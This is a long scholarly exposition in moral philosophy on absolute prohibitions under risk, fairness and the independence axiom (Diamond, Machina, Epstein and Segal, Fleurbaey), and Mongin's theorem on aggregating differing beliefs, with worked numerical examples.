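An absolute prohibition forbids a kind of act no matter how much good it would do. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, and Kant held that one must always keep a promise. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) groups these views with theories on which some goods outweigh any amount of others, such as Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

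When the facts are uncertain, a theory that forbids any risk of killing an innocent person violates continuity, as does a ministry that puts avoiding a nationwide epidemic before everything else. The theory ranks letting ten people die above any attempt to save them that carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent person.

Almost every act carries some tiny risk of breaking a serious prohibition, so a theory that forbids any such risk forbids almost everything. Criminal courts would have to close, for example, because no court can be certain that a defendant is guilty. If the prohibition applied only when we were certain of breaking it, it would apply to almost nothing. The remaining option is to set a threshold. The theory then forbids an act if the probability of a violation is above the threshold, and otherwise weighs the act's consequences.

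Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a well-known problem for probability thresholds. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless the skier is shot. An absolutist theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who is endangering others innocently. Suppose it permits shooting only if the probability that the target is a deliberate attacker is at least 0.95. For each skier this probability is 0.96, and the two probabilities are independent.

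The theory permits shooting each skier considered separately. But if we treat shooting both as one course of action, the theory forbids it, because the probability that both are deliberate attackers is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92. The same problem arises however high the threshold is, because if enough acts each just meet it, their combined probability will fall below it.

Huemer says this violates the principle that two rights don't make a wrong. If each of two acts is acceptable whether or not we do the other, then it should be acceptable to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire defuses the bomb but cutting both sets it off. Each cut is then acceptable only if we do not make the other. The skiers are not connected in this way.

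An absolutist might say that the two shots are connected because the first uses up most of the permitted risk. On that view, a court could not hold many trials. Even if each verdict were 99.9 per cent certain, the chance that all of them were right would fall below 0.95 after 52 convictions. If we count only each juror's own past risks, a new juror could convict at 95 per cent certainty, while one who had already convicted somebody at 96 per cent would need about 99 per cent.

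Another proposal applies the threshold to each possible victim separately, so that it limits only the risk to any one person. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer destroy one of ten cities at random. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the theory forbids shooting the brother but may permit destroying a city, because nobody in the ten cities faces a risk above 10 per cent.

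Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends the absolutist by arguing that we should judge each choice separately. A theory with absolute prohibitions typically forbids a lie even if it would keep us from telling five equally bad lies later. Such a theory does not require us to minimise the number of violations over a whole life, so it gives us no reason to assess the total risk of a series of acts. Each shot is permissible at 0.96, so shooting both is permissible, and the figure of 0.92, though correct, is irrelevant.

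Jackson and Smith anticipated this kind of answer and asked what happens if we can hit both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney replies that this is still two choices made in one movement, as long as we could also have shot either skier alone. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, however, there is one choice, and at 0.92 the theory forbids shooting. This reply removes the inconsistency between verdicts, but whether we may fire the same bullet at the same two people now depends on whether we could have shot only one of them, which seems morally trivial. Tarsney admits that this dependence is extremely counterintuitive and does not have a full account of how to count choices.

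Tarsney also tries to explain where a threshold might come from. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint a house this afternoon, but would rather watch a match. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than any other outcome, and breaking one is worse than any other. If you made no promise, the match is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. If there is a 50 per cent chance that you promised, painting dominates the match. At 49 per cent it does not, because the match has a 51 per cent chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has a 49 per cent chance.

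This argument yields a threshold of one half without stipulating it or assuming continuity. A theory can therefore violate continuity and still give definite advice about risk. But one half is far too low a standard for punishing or killing people. Tarsney accepts that stronger prohibitions need more than dominance, and that the obvious remedy, letting the required certainty depend on how serious the wrong would be, leads back towards weighing probabilities against values.

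Lee-Stronach argues in *Morality, Uncertainty* that some versions of absolutism fail but others may survive. A theory that judges an act only by its own risks cannot meet all of these conditions: it gives a verdict on every act, permits some risks of a violation, forbids some acts that are not certain to be violations, and treats morally equivalent acts alike. It cannot meet them all because a series of permitted risks can add up to a risk equivalent to a forbidden one. Theories that also compare an act with its alternatives can escape this result. They might, for instance, forbid any act that is more wrongful than it needs to be, which would permit risks when every option carries some. In the skier example, though, doing nothing carries no risk of killing an innocent skier, so this rule would forbid both shots unless letting people die also counts as a wrong of the same kind.

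A ranking can also satisfy continuity while implying that no amount of good justifies killing an innocent person for certain. Suppose each such killing counts as −1, while the good of saving n people counts as 0.05 × n/(n + 1), which never reaches 0.05. Shooting one skier is then worth doing, since the expected harm is 0.04 and the benefit is about 0.045. Shooting both is not, since the expected harm rises to 0.08 and the benefit only to about 0.048. This ranking orders options by expected value, so it satisfies all the VNM axioms. The two shots are no longer independent, since the second is worth taking only if we do not take the first. The drawback is that saving the second group of ten counts for almost nothing once the first group is safe, although they have just as much to lose. Many absolutists would also object that the ranking favours killing one innocent person now to avoid killing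 two later.

So a theory breaks continuity only if its priority extends to arbitrarily small probabilities, and even then the money-pump argument against it is incomplete. A ministry that followed such a theory would take a unit of welfare from Ben to remove a one-in-a-billion, or even a one-in-a-trillion, risk of killing an innocent person. Ben's loss does achieve something good by the theory's standards, though the trade looks fanatical. Gustafsson therefore calls the argument "almost a money-pump argument" and concedes that the principle behind it may be less compelling than the rule against giving something up for nothing.

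### What the charge of defect establishes for each axiom

The charge is most serious for transitivity. If Broome is right that the meaning of "better than" makes it transitive, a cyclic theory is false. If he is wrong, the theory may still be true, but people who follow it one choice at a time will in some circumstances harm others for no benefit. That is a good reason not to use it as a guide without further rules about plans and promises.

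A moral theory that violates the completeness axiom by leaving some options unranked is not defective for that reason unless it is presented as settling every choice. A theory presented that way falls short of that claim, but the remedy may be to withdraw the claim.

Violating continuity does not in itself make a moral theory defective. The main difficulty for absolute prohibitions is saying how much risk is too much without forbidding nearly everything, forbidding nearly nothing, or making the answer depend on how we divide our conduct into separate acts. Defenders have made progress on this problem, but each of their solutions has a drawback that a theory without absolute priorities avoids.

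For independence, the charge depends on whether fairness can justify a breach, and on whether people who accept one can act consistently over time.

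## Fair chances, equality and the independence axiom

Much of the resistance to independence in ethics comes from one small example. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) compared two ways of allocating a good that only one of two people can have. Suppose the good is a single course of medicine that the ministry cannot split this time. The patient who gets it has a utility of 1 and the other has 0. Each pair below lists Ada's utility first and Ben's second.

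| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Give it to Ada | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". A social ranking that satisfies independence and treats the patients equally cannot place the toss higher. Both policies have the same outcome if the coin lands heads, so by the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence, their ranking depends only on what happens if it lands tails. In that case, one policy yields (0, 1) and the other (1, 0). Equal treatment makes these outcomes equally good, so the policies are equally good.

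This reasoning seems harmless when nobody has a claim to anything. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, imagines a game show where a coin is tossed. On tails you win the contents of a locked box, and on heads a million dollars goes to the schools of Northchester. If you are indifferent between Northchester and Southchester, it should not matter which one the host names. Diamond's example also replaces one outcome with another that is equally good, but here the replacement affects how we judge the result of the other toss. Ben has less reason to complain about losing on heads if he would have won on tails. So the fairness of one result seems to depend on the other, even though heads and tails never occur together.

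Someone who ranks policies by their worst outcome rejects the sure-thing principle but keeps statewise dominance. Diamond does not have this option because, as Mongin and Pivato point out, dominance and equal treatment already lead to indifference between the toss and giving the medicine to Ada. Suppose we improve the toss slightly, so that both patients gain a little whichever way the coin lands. The improved toss has the better outcome in both states, so by dominance it is better than giving Ada the medicine. This is true however small the improvement, so unless the ranking jumps suddenly, the original toss is at least as good as giving Ada the medicine. Improving the other policy in the same way shows that it is at least as good as the toss. Anyone who agrees with Diamond, and describes the outcomes as the table does, must therefore give up dominance as well, which is a much bigger concession.

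Diamond's view has some support in ordinary practice. Epstein and Segal cite the trial of a seaman called Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, since the passengers had equal rights and no other method could guard against "partiality and oppression".

These are separate reasons. If a lottery's only purpose is to prevent favouritism, a ministry that everyone knows to be impartial can simply pick a patient, and the example does not count against independence. Diamond's objection depends on the view that a chance is itself worth something, which *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) calls the distributive view. On this view, the ministry can share chances equally even when it cannot divide the medicine.

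### The mother who might toss again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a family version of the problem. A mother has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Unlike the giver of balloons, she cannot even things out over a hundred days, because she has only one treat.

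Suppose she tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son might then point out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat outright, and that she again has both options. If she accepts this argument, she must toss again. The same argument applies after every toss, so neither child will ever get the treat.

In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond developed this kind of difficulty into a general argument for independence. It has two main premises:

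- Consistency over time: if we plan to choose one option over another should some event occur, we still prefer that option when the event occurs.
- Consequentialism: once an event has occurred, our ranking of the remaining options depends only on what can still happen. (Hammond's use of the word is narrower than the usual one in ethics.)

Suppose X is better than Y, and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands tails, we get Z. If it lands heads, we choose between X and Y. After heads, consequentialism requires us to ignore Z, so we choose X. Consistency then requires that, before the toss, we prefer the plan of choosing X to the plan of choosing Y. The first plan amounts to the lottery ½X + ½Z and the second to ½Y + ½Z, so we must rank the first lottery higher, as independence requires. The same argument applies to a biased coin.

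The mother cannot satisfy both premises. Before the first toss, she prefers a plan to toss only once over a plan to toss again if her daughter wins, because the first gives each child a one-half chance, while the second gives her daughter a one-quarter chance and her son a three-quarter chance. But once her daughter has won, a new toss looks fairer than handing over the treat if the mother considers only what can still happen.

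Machina replied by rejecting consequentialism. He argued that the mother should continue to count the risk that her children have already borne. If her daughter wins the toss, the mother still counts her son's half chance of winning when she decides what to do next. Giving her daughter the treat completes a procedure that gave each child a half chance, whereas tossing again would complete one that gave her daughter a quarter chance and her son three quarters. So she gives her daughter the treat and can tell her son that he has had his chance. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* notes that someone who takes past risks into account in this way always makes the same choice later as they would have made in advance.

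This reply shows that a person can violate independence and still act consistently. Whether acting this way is reasonable depends on why the past risk should matter. In Allais's example, it is hard to see why someone should care about tickets that are already out of the draw. The mother has a familiar reason to care, because the first toss changed what her children can fairly demand of her. Epstein and Segal therefore think that Machina's reply is much more convincing for social choices than for private ones. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) also supports the mother, arguing that if people value some prospects for their own sake, and not only for what they may lead to, their behaviour over time cannot establish that they are irrational.

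### Harsanyi's appeal to the lottery of birth

If past chances count, we need to know how far back to go. Harsanyi went back as far as possible when he replied to Diamond that the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance.

In one of Harsanyi's examples, a government could use genetic engineering to randomly redistribute everyone's genes, which affect their talents and health. Few people would think this morally better than leaving the genes as they are, although the reasoning that favours Diamond's toss might seem to favour it too.

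Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but deny that their view implies otherwise. They think a lottery is an improvement only if society is indifferent between the options and individuals disagree about them. Before anyone had genes, society might have been indifferent about who got which. Once nature has allocated them, a society that respects the earlier lottery is no longer indifferent, for the same reason that the mother isn't after the first toss. A second lottery might then make things worse.

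Another problem with Harsanyi's argument is that it would make favouritism fair. Suppose a clerk gives the medicine to her cousin instead of Ben. If the chances of birth make it fair to choose Ada outright, they make this choice fair too, since Ben might equally have been born as the cousin. Harsanyi could still criticise the clerk for damaging public trust, but Ben himself would have no complaint.

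However, Epstein and Segal do not say when the count of past chances should begin. The ministry may owe Ben no toss if the count begins before birth, but it owes him one if the count begins when he and Ada arrive at the hospital. Their theory is compatible with either answer, so a defender of Diamond needs a separate account of which past risks count as fair chances. A plausible account would exclude chances that nobody offered Ben as a way of settling his claim, including nature's lottery.

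### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome's fuller description of outcomes, which counts unfairness to Ben as part of what happens, changes the numbers in Diamond's table. Suppose that Ben loses 0.2 when he has no chance at all:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Total in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Give it to Ada | (1, −0.2) | (1, −0.2) | 0.8 |

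The toss now has the better outcome in both states, so a utilitarian who satisfies every axiom can agree with Diamond. The mother has no reason to toss again, because a treat her daughter has won fairly is already the best outcome available. Broome and Machina therefore recommend the same behaviour, but Broome includes the history in the outcome, while Machina lets it affect how the mother ranks outcomes.

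We can also use the same method to excuse violations of independence that have nothing to do with fairness. Suppose a ministry prefers the vaccine to the quarantine when there is a 50% chance that a court will impose a travel ban instead, but prefers the quarantine when the court might impose a curfew instead. This seems to violate independence, but we could remove the violation by saying that using the vaccine after narrowly avoiding a travel ban is a different outcome from using it after narrowly avoiding a curfew. If we could always redescribe outcomes in this way, the axiom would not constrain anyone's preferences.

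Broome responded that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness to Ben passes this test, and having narrowly avoided a curfew probably does not. This restriction gives the axiom content again, but the content depends on a prior judgement about which differences matter. This undermines Harsanyi's hope of starting from rational choice, because people must first settle whether an unequal chance is a real loss, which is part of their disagreement about justice.

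Redescribing the outcomes also makes it harder to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, which Savage's theorem requires. One such assignment yields "Ben goes without after losing a fair toss" in every state. But if Ben loses in every state, the toss was not fair, so the outcome's description contradicts the act that is supposed to produce it.

It also matters who suffers the loss of 0.2. If unfair treatment is bad for Ben, the loss belongs in his utility and is counted in Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. But some unfairness may be bad for nobody in particular. Suppose the ministry lets a biased clerk choose and, as far as anyone can tell, the bias is equally likely to favour either patient, so each has the same chance of the medicine as in a coin toss. If the bias harms neither patient but still makes the procedure worse, the ministry must rank the toss higher even though both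 patients are indifferent, which violates Pareto indifference.

Segal mentions an alternative by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, in which each person has a sense of fairness as well as self-interest. Ada and Ben could then prefer the toss to the clerk on grounds of fairness, and the ministry would have a unanimous preference to follow.

### A quadratic ranking in place of independence

Epstein and Segal leave the outcomes as they are and drop independence for the social ranking. They still assume that individuals satisfy all the VNM axioms, and that society's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and follows the strict form of the Pareto principle. In place of independence, they use their condition that swapping the probabilities in a mixture of two equally good lotteries makes no difference. They also add a preference for randomisation, meaning that if two lotteries are equally good for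 society, but one person prefers the first and someone else prefers the second, an even chance of each is better than either.

They prove that a ranking meets these conditions if and only if a quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents it. For two patients, this has the form

W = aU_A² + bU_B² + cU_AU_B + dU_A + eU_B,

where U_A and U_B are Ada's and Ben's expected utilities. The function must rise when either patient gains, and it must place an even mixture of two equally good but different pairs of utilities above both. The simplest example is the product U_AU_B, as long as utilities are above zero. Suppose the medicine gives a patient a utility of 10, and the one without it has 2.

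| Policy | Ada's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ada | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| One-third chance for Ada, two-thirds for Ben | 4.67 | 7.33 | 34.2 |
| Fair coin toss | 6 | 6 | 36 |

Swapping the probabilities in the second row would not change the product, and the fair toss scores highest. The function is therefore consistent with Diamond's view, and it also ranks unequal lotteries precisely.

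It also violates dominance. Suppose a weaker drug would give each patient a utility of 5 for certain. The product is then 25, so the ministry ranks the toss above the weaker drug. But it ranks the weaker drug above either result of the toss, since (10, 2) and (2, 10) each score only 20. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives a larger example. Suppose climate change will either benefit people near the poles and harm those near the equator, or do the reverse. Nobody knows which, and everyone's expected utility stays the same. Under a ranking based on expected utilities, this change counts as harmless even if both possible results count as catastrophic.

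Epstein and Segal could reply that (10, 2) is better after a fair toss than without one, so the ministry is wrong to compare the weaker drug with the numbers alone. But this is Broome's solution, and if we accept it, we no longer need to give up independence. If Epstein and Segal reject it, they violate dominance.

Their account of past chances can have harsh results too. In one of their examples, there is an indivisible unit of health and two units of money to allocate between two people, here called Ada and Ben. The health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and both units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 7, and the product of their expected utilities is 49.

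Suppose Ada wins the health before the ministry has handed out the money. If it follows the plan, she ends up with 12 and Ben with 2, a product of 24. If it gives both units of money to Ben instead, Ada has 10 and Ben has 3, a product of 30. A ministry that considered only the future would therefore change the plan in Ben's favour. To remain consistent, it must update its ranking to

W* = U_AU_B + 12U_A + 2U_B.

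The plan now scores 172 and giving Ben all the money scores 156, so Ben gets one unit. The extra terms reflect how well each person would have done if Ben had won. It is easy to accept that his lost chance ends his claim to the health, but harder to accept that it should also weaken his claim to the money, when he is now much worse off than Ada.

The product also depends on where the zero of each utility scale lies. If we add 100 to every utility in the medicine example, the fair toss is still best, but its advantage becomes tiny in proportion, and a slight fall in both patients' chances would outweigh it. Because the zero of a VNM scale is arbitrary, Epstein and Segal need comparisons of how well off people are that Harsanyi's theorem did not require. Mongin and Pivato observe that Sen's objection to interpreting VNM utility as welfare also applies to Epstein and Segal's function.

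### Equality before and after the coin lands

Diamond was concerned with equal chances, but someone may care more about how equal people are in the end. Ex ante egalitarians prefer equality in people's expected welfare, while ex post egalitarians assess the distribution of welfare in each state and then combine these assessments across states. The two views can rank policies in opposite ways. In an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, which Mongin and Pivato discuss, one policy gives two people 3 and 1 for certain. Under another, a coin toss decides who gets 4 and who gets 0. An ex ante egalitarian favours the toss because it gives both people an expectation of 2. An ex post egalitarian favours the certain policy because the toss leads to a more unequal distribution whichever way the coin lands.

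An ex post egalitarian can keep all the VNM axioms. Suppose the ministry adds up the square roots of people's welfare in each state and ranks policies by the expected value of this sum. This ranking gives priority to the worse-off and, like any ranking by expected value, satisfies the axioms. Now compare two policies, each of which uses a fair coin to decide which patient gets which level of welfare:

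| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare of each patient | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | (9, 81) | (81, 9) | 45 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Narrow gap | (25, 64) | (64, 25) | 44.5 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

Both patients rank prospects by expected welfare, so they prefer the one with the wide gap. The ministry chooses the one with the narrow gap, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any ministry will violate this principle in some cases if it keeps the axioms and gives priority to whoever ends up worse off.

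Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler propose a compromise, which evaluates a policy by several sets of weights on people and states and uses whichever gives the lowest average. In Mongin and Pivato's example of this method, giving the good to Ada scores 0.3, tossing a coin for it scores 0.4, and giving each person half a unit of utility scores 0.5. The method ranks the toss above giving the good to Ada, as Diamond does, and also favours equal final outcomes. But its ranking of the toss still conflicts with dominance. Fleurbaey objects that combining an ex ante ranking with an ex post one adds together the drawbacks of both.

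### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey keeps dominance but rejects the ex ante Pareto principle only where risk creates inequality. A plain sum of square roots also violates the principle where risk creates no inequality. Suppose Ada and Ben can both have 36 for certain, or take a gamble that gives both of them 100 or both of them 0 with equal probability. Each prefers the gamble, which has an expected value of 50. They will end up with equal amounts either way, so equality gives the ministry no reason to refuse. Yet the sum of square roots ranks the certain option higher, because the sum is 12 for that option and has an expected value of 10 for the gamble.

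To avoid this, Fleurbaey first converts each distribution into the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it. With square roots, this level is the square of the average root. For (9, 81), the average root is 6, so the distribution is as good as 36 for each patient. For (25, 64), the level is 42.25. The ministry then ranks policies by the expected value of these levels, which Fleurbaey calls the "expected equally distributed equivalent". (25, 64) still ranks above (9, 81), but the shared gamble now has a value of 50 and ranks above the certain 36.

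Fleurbaey derives this type of criterion by requiring a complete and transitive ranking to respect dominance, to follow unanimous preferences when there is no risk, and to follow them when everyone faces the same risk and is sure to share the same result. Other functions can replace the square root, giving more or less priority to the worse-off.

The criterion also distinguishes between risks that give everyone the same chance of harm. Suppose each of two people has a 50% chance of dying, with a welfare of 100 if they survive and 0 if they die.

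| Risk | Value |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of them will die | 25 |
| Each may die independently of the other | 37.5 |
| Either both will die or neither will | 50 |

Ex ante egalitarians and anyone who uses the plain sum of square roots rank these risks equally. Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a risk that is certain to kill someone is worse than one that may kill nobody. He concedes that many people find it less intuitive that the shared risk should be the best of the three, because they want to avoid catastrophes. He attributes this to a worry that a catastrophe would threaten later generations, who are not at risk in the example.

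A more serious objection is that the criterion's ranking of Ada's options depends on how well off Ben is, even when her choice doesn't affect him. Suppose Ada can have a welfare level of 36 for certain or take an even chance of 100 or 0. The criterion ranks the gamble higher if Ben's welfare is below 49, and the certain 36 higher if it is above 49. Ben's welfare would matter in this way even if he had died centuries ago, which is Fleurbaey's version of the problem about the ancient Egyptians.

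He proves that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a ranking respects dominance and also lets a group take a shared risk that all its members prefer, provided everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk. It must then essentially rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected welfare, with no priority for the worse-off. Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge. He replies that it may be reasonable to worry, as advocates of sustainability do, about our descendants becoming worse off than past generations.

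### The argument from full information and a reply

Fleurbaey defends choosing the narrow gap mainly by arguing that the patients agree on the wide gap only because neither knows which way the coin will land. If they knew, the patient who was going to get 9 would prefer the narrow gap, and the one who was going to get 81 would prefer the wide one. The ministry does not know who will lose either, but it already knows how the outcomes will be distributed. With full information it would choose the narrow gap in both states, so it should choose it now.

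Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve develop this argument with the case of two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment and a utility of 0.8. A second would leave one child fully sighted, with a utility of 1, and the other severely impaired, with a utility of 0.65. Each child has an equal chance of either outcome, so the second medicine gives each a higher expected utility, 0.825. A stranger who gave them the second medicine might say that it was the best choice for each child, given what she knew. But if she could have looked up which child would do badly, she could not have justified the choice to him by saying that his guardian was ignorant of the result. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should not rely on such ignorance when she can already tell that more information would lead her to choose the first medicine.

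A similar conflict arises in public health. In 2009 a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped some women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are cautious about applying their argument here, partly because doctors act as agents for their patients and may have a duty to promote each woman's expected interests.

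The argument requires outcomes that contain no further risk. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object that what we call an outcome often turns out, when described in more detail, to be a risky prospect. Suppose the ministry discovers that, under the narrow gap, each patient will later face a separate double-or-nothing gamble. The value of the policy falls from 42.25 to 32.25, so the wide gap, at 36, becomes better. If the ministry then discovers the same about the wide gap, the value of that policy falls to 29.25 and the order reverses again. Each patient's expected welfare stays the same throughout, so an ex ante egalitarian never has to change the ranking. Fleurbaey can reply that people often change their minds when they learn more, but he then needs to say how detailed a description has to be before the ministry can rely on it.

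An ex ante egalitarian can also use Diamond's example against the argument from full information. As it stands, Fleurbaey's criterion ranks a coin toss for the medicine no higher than giving it to Ada. Fleurbaey avoids this result by assuming, as Broome proposed, that the numbers already include any unfairness. But if a fair chance can make an unequal outcome less bad, it may do so under the wide gap as well. The patient who ends up with 9 had an even chance of 81. If that chance removed every objection to the inequality, only total welfare would matter, and the wide gap has the higher total, 90 to 89. The ministry would then choose the wide gap in both states, even with full information.

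Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that equal chances might be decisive in this way, depending on how important they are. They add that having had a chance does not compensate the loser for the welfare he missed. The reply is therefore strong against someone who objects to inequality because it is unfair, but weak against someone who gives priority to the patient with 9 because he is so badly off.

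## Savage's axioms when people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem covers Ada and Ben only if they agree about how likely each outcome is, and in disputes about public policy people often do not. Since Savage's theory allows people to have different probabilities, it would be natural to expect a version of Harsanyi's result that adds up expected utilities based on each person's own. However, Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that there is usually no such version. For two people, his theorem has these premises:

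- Both people's rankings of acts satisfy Savage's axioms.
- The social ranking satisfies them too.
- The social ranking satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle, in both its indifference version and its stricter version.
- There is at least one pair of acts that both people rank the same way.

If the two people's utility functions differ by more than the choice of unit and zero point, their probabilities must be identical. A society whose two members differ in both values and beliefs therefore cannot meet all these conditions.

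A weaker Pareto principle, which requires the social ranking to follow only those preferences that both people hold strictly, leaves one unattractive option. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the social ranking must then copy one person's ranking in every detail. The stricter principle rules out even this, because a ministry that copied Ada's ranking would be indifferent whenever she was, including when Ben had a preference.

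### Why the sum cannot be factored

Let there be only two states, in which the virus either stays stable or mutates. Ada gives these states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while Ben gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Mongin's proof begins with a version of Harsanyi's theorem, so the social value of an act is still a weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's expected utilities. Take an act that leads to outcome x if the virus is stable and to outcome y if it mutates. With equal weights, its social value is

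0.6U_A(x) + 0.4U_A(y) + 0.4U_B(x) + 0.6U_B(y).

If the social ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, there must also be a single social probability q and a single social utility function V such that, apart from a constant, the same value equals

qV(x) + (1 − q)V(y).

The terms in x require V to be proportional to 0.6U_A + 0.4U_B, and the terms in y require it to be proportional to 0.4U_A + 0.6U_B. Compare an outcome worth 10 to Ada and nothing to Ben with one worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Ada. The first sum, which applies if the virus is stable, ranks Ada's outcome higher, by 6 to 4. The second, which applies if it mutates, ranks Ben's higher by the same scores, so no single V can match both rankings. Changing the weights on Ada and Ben does not help unless one of them gets zero weight, because Ada's weight relative to Ben's is always 2.25 times as large in the stable state as in the other.

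The difficulty disappears if Ada and Ben share either their probabilities or their utilities. If they share probabilities, we can factor out the probability of each state, leaving Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. If they share a utility function, we can factor out the utilities instead, and the social probability is a weighted average of Ada's and Ben's probabilities, which here would be 0.5.

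Mongin and Pivato note that larger groups allow further exceptions. For example, if Ben and Cleo have the same utility function, and their probabilities for a stable virus are 0.4 and 0.6, the sum of their expected utilities is the same as if both had 0.5. If Ada also has 0.5, the ministry can add all three expected utilities and satisfy Savage's axioms, although everyone's beliefs differ and Ada's values differ from the others'. But if Ben changes his probability to 0.41 and the weights stay equal, the sum no longer satisfies the axioms.

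### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin and Pivato use a bet to illustrate what goes wrong. In the following version, a scheme helps one person and harms the other, and which person it helps depends on what the virus does. Without the scheme, both have a utility of 0.

| | Virus stable | Virus mutates |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ben's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ada's utility from the scheme | 20 | −10 |
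| Ben's utility from the scheme | −10 | 20 |

Ada's expected utility from the scheme is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, and so is Ben's. Both prefer the scheme to no scheme, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires the ministry to prefer it too. Yet each gains 20 in the state where the other loses 10. They disagree about which state is more likely and about which state they want, and these disagreements cancel out to give the same expected utility.

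Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an article he wrote in 1997. He argues that people's preferences give society a reason to act only because of the reasons behind them, so an observer judging on everyone's behalf must consider both. If people prefer the same option for incompatible reasons, the observer has no single reason to adopt. The argument does not depend on anyone being irrational, since Ada and Ben each satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

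Mongin's principle seems too broad if it covers every difference in reasons. Ada may want a bridge so she can visit her sister, and Ben may want it so he can sell cheese in the next town. Both can get what they want, so the ministry seems to have no reason to discount their agreement. The case is different when their reasons include conflicting beliefs about the same facts, because Ada and Ben cannot both be right to think that the odds favour them.

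Even then, the conclusion they share may be sound. The scheme adds 10 to their total utility whether or not the virus mutates, and if both gave the mutation a probability of 0.5, each would still expect to gain 5. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a more troubling case in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means death. Each also thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, and both prefer to fight. No shared belief could lead both men to prefer the duel, since each man's chance of winning would have to be above five-sixths.

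Gilboa and colleagues argue that society cannot use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not conclude that anyone should stop it. This distinction matters for other risks that people voluntarily take with each other. When two investors trade shares because each thinks the other is wrong about the price, a ministry can allow the trade without judging that it makes the world better.

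Dietrich reports that Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler later proposed a principle under which unanimous preferences count only if people could all have them while sharing a single set of beliefs. The scheme meets this condition, but the duel does not.

### Giving up part of Savage's theory

Rejecting the sure-thing principle is not enough to avoid the problem the theorem raises, even though the theorem assumes all of Savage's axioms. A variation on the medicine case shows why. The ministry has one indivisible course of medicine and must decide now who will get it in each state. Policy X gives it to Ada if the virus is stable and to Ben if it mutates. Policy Y does the reverse, but also gives each of them a small extra benefit. Each pair lists Ada's utility first.

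| Policy | Virus stable | Virus mutates | Ada expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 6 | 6 |
| Y | (1, 11) | (11, 1) | 5 | 5 |

Both patients prefer X, because each would get the medicine in the state they think more likely. But if the ministry treats the patients equally, Y has the better outcome in both states. In the stable state, (1, 11) is as good as (11, 1), which is better for both patients than (10, 0), and the same reasoning applies if the virus mutates. Statewise dominance therefore requires the ministry to choose Y, while the ex ante Pareto principle requires it to choose X. The argument does not use the sure-thing principle or depend on equal treatment, since we could construct a similar case from any two outcomes that the ministry ranks equally and the patients rank in opposite ways.

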